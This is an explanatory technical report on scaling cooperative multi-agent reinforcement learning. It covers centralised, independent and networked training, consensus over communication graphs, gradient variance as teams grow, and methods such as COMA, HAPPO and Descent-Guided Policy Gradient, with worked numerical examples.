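# Scaling cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: centralised and decentralised training over limited communication graphs

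## What are centralised, decentralised and networked training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment at once, and in the cooperative kind they all try to increase the same total reward. Researchers apply it to traffic signals, robot teams, power grids and sensor networks.

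Such a team can learn in three ways. In centralised training, a central system gathers data from all the agents and improves them together. In decentralised training, each agent learns alone from what it observes. In networked training, the agents learn side by side and exchange messages with a few neighbours. The choice may hardly matter with three agents, but with three hundred it can determine whether learning works at all.

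### One traffic signal learning alone

Take three traffic signals, A, B and C, along a one-way road that runs east. Every ten seconds each signal gives green either to the road or to its side street. Consider B on its own first. The *state* is the set of queue lengths at its junction, the *action* is the choice of who gets green, and the *reward* is minus the number of cars left waiting. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

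return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a car waiting ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a car waiting now. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the signal keeps following its current policy.

No one hands the signal its value function, so it has to estimate one. *Temporal-difference learning* does this step by step, without waiting for the whole return to arrive. In the form that Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give, the update after each step is

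V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*. Suppose B's estimate for the current state is −40. It gives green to the side street, five cars wait, and the estimate for the next state is −30. The new evidence puts the value at −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32, so the error is +8, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from −40 to −39.2.

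An *actor-critic* method puts that error to a second use. The *critic* is the value estimate and the *actor* is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. An error of +8 means that things went better than the critic predicted, so the actor raises the probability of the action it has just taken:

θ ← θ + α · error · ∇ log π(a|s)

The product of the error and the gradient term is a noisy sample of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which the return rises fastest. REINFORCE, a simpler method, uses no critic and multiplies the gradient term by the whole observed return, which typically makes the sample noisier. In a team, the noise tends to grow with the number of agents because the other agents' random choices also affect the reward.

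### The team problem

Now bring back A and C. B's queue depends on when A releases its cars, and whatever B lets through arrives at C. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its ingredients, as Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets them out, are:

- N agents, and a set of states s that describe the whole environment (every queue at every junction);
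- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice by each makes up a *joint action* a = (a₁, …, a_N);
- a transition probability T(s, a, s′), which depends on the joint action;
- a reward R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
- a *local observation* oᵢ for each agent, typically much less than the full state;
- a discount factor γ, or a fixed number of steps.

Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ) depends on hᵢ, the history of its own observations and actions. The joint policy is the product of these local policies, and the team's goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)]. History matters because a single observation can leave out important information. For example, B's detector may show four cars whether or not a column of traffic is on its way from A. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse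 than policies with memory.

If every signal could see every queue, a planner could compute the best joint action for each state and give each signal its component to follow. With only local observation, signal A may be unable to follow its component, because the right action may depend on a queue at C that A cannot see.

Work on networked agents often starts from a slightly different model. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) give each agent its own reward Rⁱ, which only that agent observes. The goal is to maximise the long-run average of R̄ = (1/N)ΣRⁱ. A shared reward is the special case in which all the Rⁱ are equal. Averaging across agents makes the problem cooperative, because a traffic signal that maximised only its own reward would send its cars into the next junction's queue. Dividing by N doesn't change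 which policy is optimal.

In the Dec-POMDP, the agents share a reward but see only part of the state. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, and only the rewards are private. Their convergence theorems assume this full view, so they do not directly cover traffic signals that receive data only from their own detectors.

### Why the joint problem grows so fast

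If each signal has two actions, three signals have 2³ = 8 joint actions and ten have 1,024. The number of joint states grows in the same way. If each junction's queue has ten possible levels, a single table with a value for every joint state and joint action of N signals needs 20^N entries, whereas N separate tables, one per signal, need 20N in total.

| Signals (N) | Joint actions (2^N) | Entries in one joint table (20^N) | Entries in N separate tables (20N) |
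|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10¹³ | 200 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10²⁶ | 400 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10⁶⁵ | 1,000 |

The separate tables are small because they leave out what the other signals are doing, which has its own drawback. A common alternative to the joint table is a neural network or another function with far fewer parameters. This solves the storage problem, but the network must still generalise from the few situations encountered in training to an exponentially large set.

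Giving policies memory increases the number of possible policies further. If each signal has two possible observations and acts for four steps, it can face 15 observation histories, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies. Three such signals have about 3.5 × 10¹³ joint policies. Finding the best policy for a fully observed problem takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, while a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. These are worst cases, and practical methods do not enumerate policies. The difficulty also depends on more than N. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* that some benchmarks with fewer agents are harder to scale than others with more, because the agents depend on one another more closely.

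### Four regimes

The regimes differ in who has which information, and this can change between training and *execution*, when the agents only act.

| Regime | What the learner sees in training | What agent i acts on in execution | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Every agent's observations and actions, and the reward | A command from a controller that sees all histories | CTE, CTCE |
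| Centralised training with decentralised execution | Every agent's observations and actions, the rewards, often the full state | Its own history | CTDE |
| Independent training | Agent i's own observations and actions, and its reward | Its own history | DTE, DTDE, "decentralised", "fully decentralised" |
| Networked training | Agent i's own data, plus messages from its neighbours | Its own observations, in some designs also neighbours' messages | "Decentralised", "distributed", "fully decentralised", sometimes DTDE |

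*Central control* treats the team as one large agent, so any single-agent method applies, but it leads to the exponential growth shown in the table above. It can still work at scale with enough engineering. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, controls all its units with one central agent and handles the huge action space by choosing the parts of each action one after another.

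*CTDE* uses the central view only during training. A typical version trains one critic on all agents' data and uses it to improve N separate actors, which then run on their own. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces it to the team decision theory of the 1950s. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and applies the term to any method that trains with information unavailable during execution. CTDE needs a separate training phase, usually in a simulator. *Centralised training* covers both CTDE and central control, since in both one learner uses the data of all agents.

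In *independent training*, each signal runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other signals as part of its environment. This needs no simulator and no radio. But that environment keeps changing as the other signals learn, which breaks the assumption behind the single-agent convergence proofs. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but often perform acceptably in practice.

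*Networked training* has no central controller either, but the agents communicate with each other while they learn. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) argue for this approach in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* on the grounds that a central controller concentrates all the traffic in one place and brings down the whole system if it fails.

The labels are used inconsistently, especially "decentralised training", which can mean either independent or networked training. Geng and colleagues use it for agents that learn without communication, while Cheruiyot and colleagues use "decentralised" for a group that communicates peer to peer over a graph. "Fully decentralised" is also ambiguous. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reserves it for agents that exchange nothing, but Zhang and colleagues use it in the title of a method that relies on exchange between agents,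 and *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies it to a method whose agents average their critics. Even the abbreviation DTDE covers agents that give each other advice in *CCKS*, by Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026).

A reader who sees "decentralised training" in a title cannot tell whether the agents learned independently or exchanged information over a network. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, studied very large populations of interchangeable agents and proved that the data requirements of networked learning lie between those of centralised and independent learning. For the cooperative version of that problem, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) reports that networked agents learned faster than centralised or independent agents. Because the two regimes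 behave differently, this report uses the terms "independent" and "networked", and keeps "decentralised" only where a source's own title or label contains it.

### Who affects whom, and who talks to whom

The word "network" can also refer to two different graphs. The *interaction graph* has a link from one agent to another if the first agent's state or actions directly affect the second's next state or reward. On the one-way road, it has links from A to B and from B to C because cars travel in that direction. The *communication graph* has a link from one agent to another if the first can send training messages to the second, which depends on cables and radios. If a cable connects A to C and B has only a weak radio link with C, then A and C are neighbours in the communication graph even though no car passes directly between them.

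Jing, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions*, use four separate graphs, more than most work does: one for which agents' states affect which agents' dynamics, one for which agents observe each other, one for which agents' states and actions affect which agents' rewards, and one for communication. Other work merges the interaction graphs into one. For example, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an "influence graph" in which each agent's next state and reward depend only on the agents with links into it and on any state variables common to all agents. They list traffic signal control as one suitable application.

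A communication graph shows which agents can exchange messages, while an interaction graph shows which agents affect each other, and confusion arises when a paper treats one as the other. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) groups two lines of theory under the heading "network of agents". In Zhang and colleagues' work, the network carries messages and any agent may affect any other. In the other line, agents affect only their neighbours. Results from one do not automatically apply to the other, because a limited interaction graph makes the problem itself easier by reducing the influence of distant agents, whereas a limited communication graph leaves the problem as hard as before and restricts how it can be solved.

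Messages also differ in when they are needed. Training messages typically carry critic parameters or reward estimates, and they can stop once learning stops. Execution messages carry information such as queue lengths or positions, and a policy that relies on them needs them for as long as it runs. A system can have either kind without the other. The processors of Rashwan and colleagues train centrally, under CTDE, but during execution they choose at each step which neighbours to contact and incur a penalty for communicating. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, neighbours exchange critic parameters throughout learning, while each agent picks its action from the state alone. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026), each drone's policy uses the relative information of exactly two neighbours, so the communication load per drone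 stays constant as the swarm grows. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) mentions that agents can also learn what to send when bandwidth or delay is the bottleneck.

### The consensus step

Most networked methods rest on one simple operation. Each agent keeps its own copy of some parameters, usually the critic's. It updates that copy from its own data and then replaces it with a weighted average of its own copy and its neighbours' copies. This averaging is the *consensus step*:

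xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The *weight matrix* W holds the averaging weights. Row i belongs to the receiver: Wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to what arrives from agent j. Each row sums to one, and Wᵢⱼ is zero if j has no link to i. (The prose of Zhang and colleagues describes the entry as the weight on a message from i to j, but their update formula uses it as here. With symmetric weights the difference vanishes. With one-way links it does not.)

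Suppose the signals can exchange messages in both directions along a line, A–B–C. The Metropolis rule, a common way to set the weights, gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts. B has two neighbours, so both links get 1/3, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own copy.

| Receiver | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
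| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose A encounters a traffic jam and updates one of its critic's parameters to 12, while B's and C's copies are still 0. The team average is 4. After one consensus step the three copies are 8, 4 and 0, so A's update has not yet reached C. After two steps they are 6.67, 4 and 1.33, and after three they are 5.78, 4 and 2.22. The average stays at 4 because the columns of W also sum to one. After sixteen steps, every copy is within 0.01 of the average.

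The eigenvalues of W determine how fast the copies agree. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one averaging step multiplies a particular pattern of values, and here they are 1, 2/3 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The eigenvalue 2/3 corresponds to the pattern in which A is above the average and C is below it by the same amount, so each step multiplies A's excess by 2/3, taking it from 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. The *spectral gap* is one minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue, here 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If A and C also had a direct link, the Metropolis rule would set every entry of W to 1/3, the gap would be 1, and a single step would produce exact agreement. A server that collects all the copies and sends back their plain average has the same effect. With few links, the gap is often small and agreement is slow.

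For a fixed symmetric W like this one, one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions on the weights requires the square of the second-largest eigenvalue magnitude to be below one. Here it is 4/9. This is equivalent to requiring a positive spectral gap, though they do not use that term. Any positive gap is enough, so their theorem guarantees eventual convergence on both well-linked and barely linked graphs, but it gives no estimate of how long either takes.

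### Two meanings of "weakly connected"

A directed graph is *strongly connected* if every agent can reach every other by following links in their direction. It is *weakly connected* if every agent can reach every other when the directions of the links are ignored. In graph theory, "weakly connected" therefore doesn't mean having few or poor links, as it would in ordinary speech. When all links run both ways, the two conditions are equivalent, so a chain of a hundred signals in which each communicates only with its neighbours is strongly connected, however slowly the signals reach agreement.

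A graph with one-way links can be weakly connected without being strongly connected. For example, if A sends only to B, B sends only to C, and C sends to no one, then C cannot reach A. Suppose B and C each give half the weight to their own copy and half to the one they receive. Starting again from 12, 0 and 0, all three copies converge to 12. If instead C starts at 12 and the others at 0, all three converge to 0, and what C learned is lost. The spectral gap is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the two-way line, so the agents agree faster, but not on the average. Adding a link from C to A, with the same half-and-half weights, makes the graph strongly connected and restores the average of 4, with the gap still at 1/2.

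Below, *sparse* describes a graph with few links, and "weakly connected" has only its strict meaning for directed graphs. A sparse graph delays agreement, whereas one-way links can change the objective the team ends up pursuing.

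## Why does each agent's gradient get noisier as the team grows, and what reduces the noise?

An agent that learns from a shared reward has to estimate how much its own action contributed to that reward, and the other agents' random choices make this harder. Even a one-step game that needs no coordination shows how large the effect is.

### The sum-of-choices game

N agents each choose 0 or 1 once, and the team's reward R is the sum of their choices. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, and every θᵢ starts at 1/2. The expected reward is θ₁ + … + θ_N, so the true gradient for each agent is 1, which means every agent should choose 1 more often.

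The agents don't have this formula. They play, observe R, and multiply it by the term ∇ log π from the actor's update. This term, the *score*, is +2 if agent i chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. Most methods first subtract a *baseline* from the reward, here the mean reward N/2. The score averages to zero, so a baseline that does not depend on agent i's own action leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it can remove a lot of noise. The sampled gradient is then

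gᵢ = (R − N/2) × score

Suppose there are three agents and agent 1 chooses 1. If both others also choose 1, the sample is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If only one does, it is 1. If neither does, it is −1, and agent 1 wrongly learns to choose 1 less often. In general, gᵢ equals 1, plus 1 for every other agent that chose the same as agent i, minus 1 for every agent that chose the opposite. The other agents' contributions are due to chance and average out to zero, so the mean of gᵢ is 1, but each adds 1 to the variance, for a total of N − 1.

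| Agents (N) | Variance of one sample | Samples with the right sign | Samples to average for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 200 |
| 11 | 10 | 62% | 1,000 |
| 101 | 100 | 54% | 10,000 |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 51% | 100,000 |

With a thousand other agents, a single sample is hardly better than a coin toss. Without the baseline, the variance would be even higher, at N² + N − 1, or about 10,300 for N = 101.

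Now suppose agent i has a critic that outputs the expected reward for each of the agent's two actions, averaged over what the other agents might do. Its values are (N − 1)/2 for choosing 0 and (N + 1)/2 for choosing 1. Subtracting N/2 leaves −1/2 or +1/2, and multiplying by the score always gives 1, so the variance is 0 for any number of agents.

### How fast the noise can grow

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a theorem on this comparison for games with many states and steps. They compare two estimators of agent i's gradient that have the same mean. One uses a joint critic Q(s, a), which depends on all agents' actions. The other uses a local critic Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), which is the average of Q over the other agents' actions.

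The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a joint action is than the policy's average. It is the sum of one term per agent. If we reveal the agents' actions one at a time, in any order, each agent's term is the change in expected return when its action becomes known.

For example, suppose two agents each choose 1 with probability 1/2 and get a reward of 1 only if both choose 1. Before either choice is revealed, the expected reward is 1/4. It rises to 1/2 when agent 1 is revealed to have chosen 1, and to 1 when agent 2 is too. Each agent's term is the increase from revealing its choice, so the terms are 1/4 for agent 1 and 1/2 for agent 2, which sum to the joint advantage of 3/4. Revealing agent 2's choice first would swap the terms but leave the sum unchanged.

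The bound follows in four steps:

1. Since the two estimators have the same mean, the difference between their variances is the average of |score|² × (Q − Qᵢ)².
2. The score's length is at most some constant B.
3. Q − Qᵢ is the joint advantage of all the other agents, given agent i's action. Because the advantage splits into terms, its variance is at most the sum of the variances of the others' *local advantages*. Agent j's local advantage is how much its action beats its own average while everyone else's action stays fixed. Let εⱼ be its largest absolute value, and ε the largest εⱼ.
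4. Summing over time steps with weights γ^(2t) gives the factor 1/(1 − γ²).

The result is

Var(joint critic) − Var(local critic) ≤ B² Σ_{j≠i} εⱼ² / (1 − γ²) ≤ (N − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

In the sum-of-choices game the score has size 2, so B = 2. Each agent's choice is worth 1/2 more or less than its average, so ε = 1/2. There is only one step, so γ = 0. The bound is (N − 1)(1/2 × 2)² = N − 1. This equals the difference calculated above, so no smaller bound of this form can hold for all games.

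The bound grows with the horizon because the factor 1/(1 − γ²) rises from about 5 at γ = 0.9 to about 50 at γ = 0.99. The middle expression in the formula is often more informative than the last one because it accounts for how much each agent affects the return. If only three of a hundred agents can affect the return by much, only three terms in the sum are large. For the same reason, summing only nearby agents' values can reduce the noise when influence fades with distance.

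### A local critic has to learn its averages first

Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics return exact values when they show that the local critic gives a less noisy gradient. No agent starts with an exact critic, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer independent training.

Suppose agent i in the sum-of-choices game estimates the value of each of its two actions from M plays, about half with each action. Its gradient estimate is the difference between the two values, which has a variance of about (N − 1)/M. Averaging M raw gradient samples gives the same variance, so estimating the values first only moves the noise from the actor's gradient samples to the critic's estimates.

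A critic can carry over data from earlier updates, but in a team that data goes stale as the other agents change their policies. If a hundred other agents each raise their probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected reward rises by 10 whatever agent i does, while agent i's own choice changes it by 1, which is the difference the critic has to estimate. If agent i happened to choose 1 more often after the change than before, its critic will attribute some of the others' improvement to that action.

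A joint critic doesn't have this problem in the one-step game, because the reward for a given joint action never changes. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave this as a main motive for MADDPG, in which each agent's critic takes in the actions of all agents. They also wrote that a centralised critic reduces the variance of the gradient. This claim and the theorem concern different sources of noise, so they don't conflict. When a critic takes in only agent i's action, the other agents' choices cause unexplained variation in its training data, which a joint critic can account for. Once both critics are exact, however, the joint critic's output still varies with the other agents' actions, and this adds noise to the actor's update.

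### Low variance can still mean a useless gradient

Dividing the reward in the sum-of-choices game by N reduces the variance from N − 1 to (N − 1)/N², which shrinks as the team grows. The division does not help learning, which depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient. The true gradient also shrinks, from 1 to 1/N, so the standard deviation is still √(N − 1) times the mean.

Lowe and colleagues give a more extreme example in their appendix. N agents again choose 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, but the reward is 1 if they all choose 1 and 0 otherwise. (Their proposition states the reward as 1 whenever all actions are the same, but the proof uses the all-ones version. With the stated reward, the true gradient at 1/2 would be zero, so no direction would be correct.) Without a baseline, a sampled gradient is zero unless every agent chooses 1, which has probability 0.5^N. This is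 a quarter of samples with two agents, one in 1,024 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty.

The variance falls as agents are added, from 0.75 with two agents to 0.004 with ten, but the true gradient falls faster, from 0.5 to 0.002. With N agents, the ratio of the gradient estimate's mean to its standard deviation is 1/√(2^N − 1), which is about 0.58 for two agents and 0.03 for ten. (Lowe and colleagues drop a factor of 2 from the score, so their formula gives a quarter of these variances, but the ratio is the same.)

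The same game shows how loose the bound of Kuba and colleagues can be. If everyone else has chosen 1, agent i's choice is worth half a point more or less than average, so ε is 1/2 as before and the bound is again N − 1. With ten agents, the bound is 9, but the actual excess variance is 0.004. Linear growth is the worst case, and a team can be in serious trouble even when its excess variance is far below the bound.

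An exact local critic would also solve this game. It would assign a value of 0.5^(N−1) to choosing 1 and zero to choosing 0, so with the mean reward subtracted, every sampled gradient would favour choosing 1. But a critic trained from scratch can learn these values only from rewards, and the team needs about 2^N plays to get its first reward.

### Better baselines

The mean reward is a crude baseline because it ignores what the other agents did on this occasion. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, subtracts a more specific quantity. It uses a joint critic to calculate the expected return if the others had acted exactly as they did and agent i had drawn its action afresh from its policy:

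b(s, a₋ᵢ) = Σ_{a′} πᵢ(a′|s) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. In the sum-of-choices game, this baseline is the sum of the others' choices plus 1/2. Subtracting it from R leaves −1/2 or +1/2, so the sampled gradient is always 1, as it was with the exact local critic. Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's excess variance over the local-critic estimator is at most (εᵢBᵢ)²/(1 − γ²). Bᵢ is the maximum length of agent i's own score, and the bound no longer contains N. The theorem again assumes an exact critic, but COMA's critic has to learn the value of joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with N.

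COMA's baseline removes variation unrelated to agent i, but this hardly helps in the all-ones game, where the problem is that agent i's action rarely matters. The action makes a difference only when every other agent has chosen 1, so agent i's COMA gradient is zero in all other cases. With ten agents, agent i gets a useful sample once in 512 plays, compared with once in 1,024 without the baseline.

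COMA also leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises the total variance. Like COMA's, it is an average of Q over agent i's possible actions, but it weights each action by its probability times the squared length of its score:

b* = E[Q · |score|²] / E[|score|²]

For a softmax policy, which turns a list of numbers into action probabilities, rare actions have longer scores and so count for more. Their toy example has a single agent with three actions while the others' actions stay fixed:

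| Action | Probability | Value Q | Q minus COMA's baseline (11.7) | Q minus the optimal baseline (43.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

COMA's baseline is close to the value of the action the agent usually takes, so a rare good action produces a very large update. The optimal baseline lies between the extremes and reduces the variance by about a third, from 1,015 with COMA's baseline to 673. With no baseline, the same formulas give a variance of about 1,320.

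Kuba and colleagues then added the optimal baseline to MAPPO, a widely used method that trains the agents' policies with a centralised critic, and measured the standard deviation of the gradient's norm on eight tasks. The standard deviation fell from 6.67 to 2.20 on a StarCraft II map in which three units fight five, and they report a reduction of 40% on a map with 27 learning agents. The drops were much smaller on simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, from 33.65 to 30.64 for a six-agent robot and from 82.45 to 79.67 for a three-agent one, and the second drop was within the standard errors. The largest of these reductions came with only three agents, although they write that the baseline helps more as the number of agents increases. On one of the harder StarCraft maps, adding the baseline raised the win rate from zero to 90%.

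Researchers now use the same idea to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the plain shared reward as the special case in which the baseline is zero. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several models each write an answer and a router picks one to deploy. It splits the gradient's variance into a floor that no baseline can remove, a part due to the distance from the best baseline, and a part due to errors in estimating the training signal. A theoretically better baseline can therefore perform worse than a cruder one if it is hard to estimate. In a pre-registered experiment on school mathematics problems with nine agents, a signal based on each agent's contribution learned faster than the shared reward and tolerated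 twice the learning rate. With three agents, the two showed no detectable difference, as expected if the noise comes from the other agents.

Ben-Gal and Tong also examine the shortcut of rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked. This removes the noise caused by the other agents' luck, but it changes what the agents learn. Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and both agents have the right answer. Removing agent 1 would not lower the team's reward, yet agent 1 earns 0.8 on average. It therefore learns to get picked, even at the expense of a teammate who would have done just as well.

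### Taking turns, averaging and sharing parameters

HAPPO and HATRPO take another approach and update the agents one after another in random order, with each update accounting for the changes just made to the earlier agents. Because the advantage splits into one term per agent, the team is guaranteed never to get worse from one round to the next if the values are exact.

The agents estimate those values from data collected before the round began. Each agent therefore has to reweight the data by the product of the ratios of new to old action probabilities for every agent that has already updated. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, construct a majority-vote game in which the expected product for the m-th agent is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2, which is above 300 for the seventeenth agent. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated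 humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the advantage estimate rose roughly exponentially with an agent's place in the order and at times reached a million. The random order spreads this variance across the agents. Le and Ta clip the product to cap the variance, and this beat the unclipped methods on most of the benchmarks they tried. Sequential updates also take longer as N grows, since each agent waits for the ones before it.

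Mean-field methods replace the other agents' individual actions with their average or distribution. In the sum-of-choices game, the average choice of a thousand agents hardly varies from one play to the next, so a critic has much less to learn. The approximation works well for large populations of interchangeable agents but poorly when each agent has its own role.

Sharing parameters is simpler still. If all agents in the sum-of-choices game use one common θ, the true gradient is N and the variance of a sample is 2N(N − 1), so the standard deviation is never more than about 1.4 times the mean, for any number of agents. The coincidences that distorted each agent's separate gradient now largely cancel, because the team makes only one decision about how to change θ. Many experiments use a common policy, which requires similar agents or an extra input that identifies each one. The linear growth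 in the theorem is for agents with separate parameters, so it doesn't carry over directly to those experiments.

### Descent-Guided Policy Gradient

All of these methods try to extract a cleaner signal from the shared return. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) adds a signal from outside that return. Engineers often have a mathematical model that roughly describes a well-run system. In a data centre, for example, a textbook answer is that each server should carry load in proportion to its capacity. Such a model can provide a target for the whole system, although it can't specify what an individual agent should do.

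Let x be the vector of server loads and x̃ the target, which Yang and Liu call the reference. The squared distance d = ½|x − x̃|² measures how far off the system is. Each agent places one job, and its *influence vector* zᵢ records how its choice changes the loads. The derivative of d with respect to agent i's action is the inner product ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩. If an agent sends a four-core job to a server that ends up with a load of 30 against a target of 24, the derivative is 4 × 6 = 24. A positive number means that the choice pushed the system away from the target, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. The update combines this with the ordinary policy gradient:

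ĝᵢ = [(1 − α) × return − α × ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩] × score

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The return depends on every agent's action, but the guidance term depends only on the server the agent chose. If only a few jobs reach any one server per step, the guidance term's variance stays bounded as N grows. Agents don't use the model during execution.

Yang and Liu measured the two variances in a congestion game small enough to allow exact gradients. N agents each assign one unit of demand to one of N resources with different capacities, and the shared cost is the sum over resources of load squared divided by capacity. For each of five random draws of policies and capacities, they kept the policies fixed and sampled 4,000 joint actions. The variance of the standard estimator, with the exact mean reward as its baseline, rose from 8.9 at N = 5 to about 5,700 at N = 1,500. The variance of the guidance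 term levelled off at about 2 from N = 100.

The growth agrees with Kuba and colleagues' theorem, but the standard estimator is a weak comparison here. COMA's baseline would cancel every part of the cost that agent i's choice doesn't affect. The remainder depends only on the loads of the resources the agent might have chosen, and the mean loads stay below 2.1 at every scale tested. With an exact joint critic, COMA's variance would therefore stay bounded in this game too. Yang and Liu's table of methods nevertheless lists COMA's variance as growing linearly with N. The reason given is that COMA reduces only the noise from the agent's own actions, but Kuba and colleagues prove the reverse. The table also lists HAPPO's variance as constant, which contradicts Le and Ta's measurements.

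Yang and Liu prove that the combined estimator's variance is independent of N at the best choice of α, but that choice approaches 1 as N grows, and at α = 1 the estimator ignores the reward. For any fixed α below 1, the variance still includes (1 − α)² times the standard variance, which grows with N. In the congestion game with N = 1,500 and α = 0.9, this term is about 57, compared with 1.6 from the guidance term. Their bound on the number of training iterations holds α fixed but treats the variance as constant, so the bound's independence from N doesn't follow. Combining the estimators still reduces the standard variance term from about 5,700 to 57, but it does so by relying mostly on the model instead of the reward.

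### How it performed against MAPPO and IPPO

The main test is a simulated data centre in which N agents place incoming jobs on N servers of twelve types. The reward penalises queues and energy use. Yang and Liu compared their method, DG-PG, with MAPPO and with IPPO, a similar method in which each agent has a local value function. The scores are means over five training runs, and closer to zero is better. With two agents the three methods performed about equally well. With more agents they separated:

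| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 ± 0.38 | −21.63 ± 0.77 | −23.04 ± 0.29 |
| 10 | −9.69 ± 0.23 | −29.40 ± 2.07 | −28.71 ± 2.81 |

MAPPO and IPPO trained for 500 episodes and DG-PG for only 200, but DG-PG had an analytical model of a well-run data centre, while the other two had to learn what one looks like from rewards alone. The experiment shows that this knowledge helps a great deal, but not that DG-PG makes better use of the same information. The closest comparison to a fair test was a single MAPPO run with five agents and an extra reward for balanced servers. The extra reward had a negligible effect, which suggests that the per-agent form of the guidance matters, though one run is weak evidence.

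All three methods used linear models in this comparison because MAPPO and IPPO failed to learn good policies with neural networks in about twenty attempts. Some of those attempts had only two agents, and a single teammate adds little noise, so team size can't be the whole explanation. Yang and Liu also attribute the failures to the environment, which has mixed servers, changing arrival rates and two kinds of jobs. MAPPO has worked with larger teams elsewhere, including on the 27-agent StarCraft map used by Kuba and colleagues.

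DG-PG then ran alone, with neural networks and up to 1,500 agents, on job scheduling and on a second task in which the agents are power generators that must meet fluctuating demand at low cost. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above; DG-PG scores −13.19 here at N = 10.

| Agents | Scheduling: DG-PG | Scheduling: Best-Fit | Power: DG-PG | Power: standard control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
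| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −13.99 | −18.53 |
| 100 | −10.84 | −10.77 | −16.30 | −18.37 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −14.72 | −18.36 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −13.83 | −18.49 |

Best-Fit is a simple central rule that puts each job on the fullest server with room for it. Standard control is automatic generation control, which grid operators use to keep the frequency steady. DG-PG took an average of five episodes in scheduling and seven in power dispatch to come within 10% of its final training reward, with no clear trend in N. With 1,500 agents, the scheduling run reached that level in about 35 minutes on a laptop.

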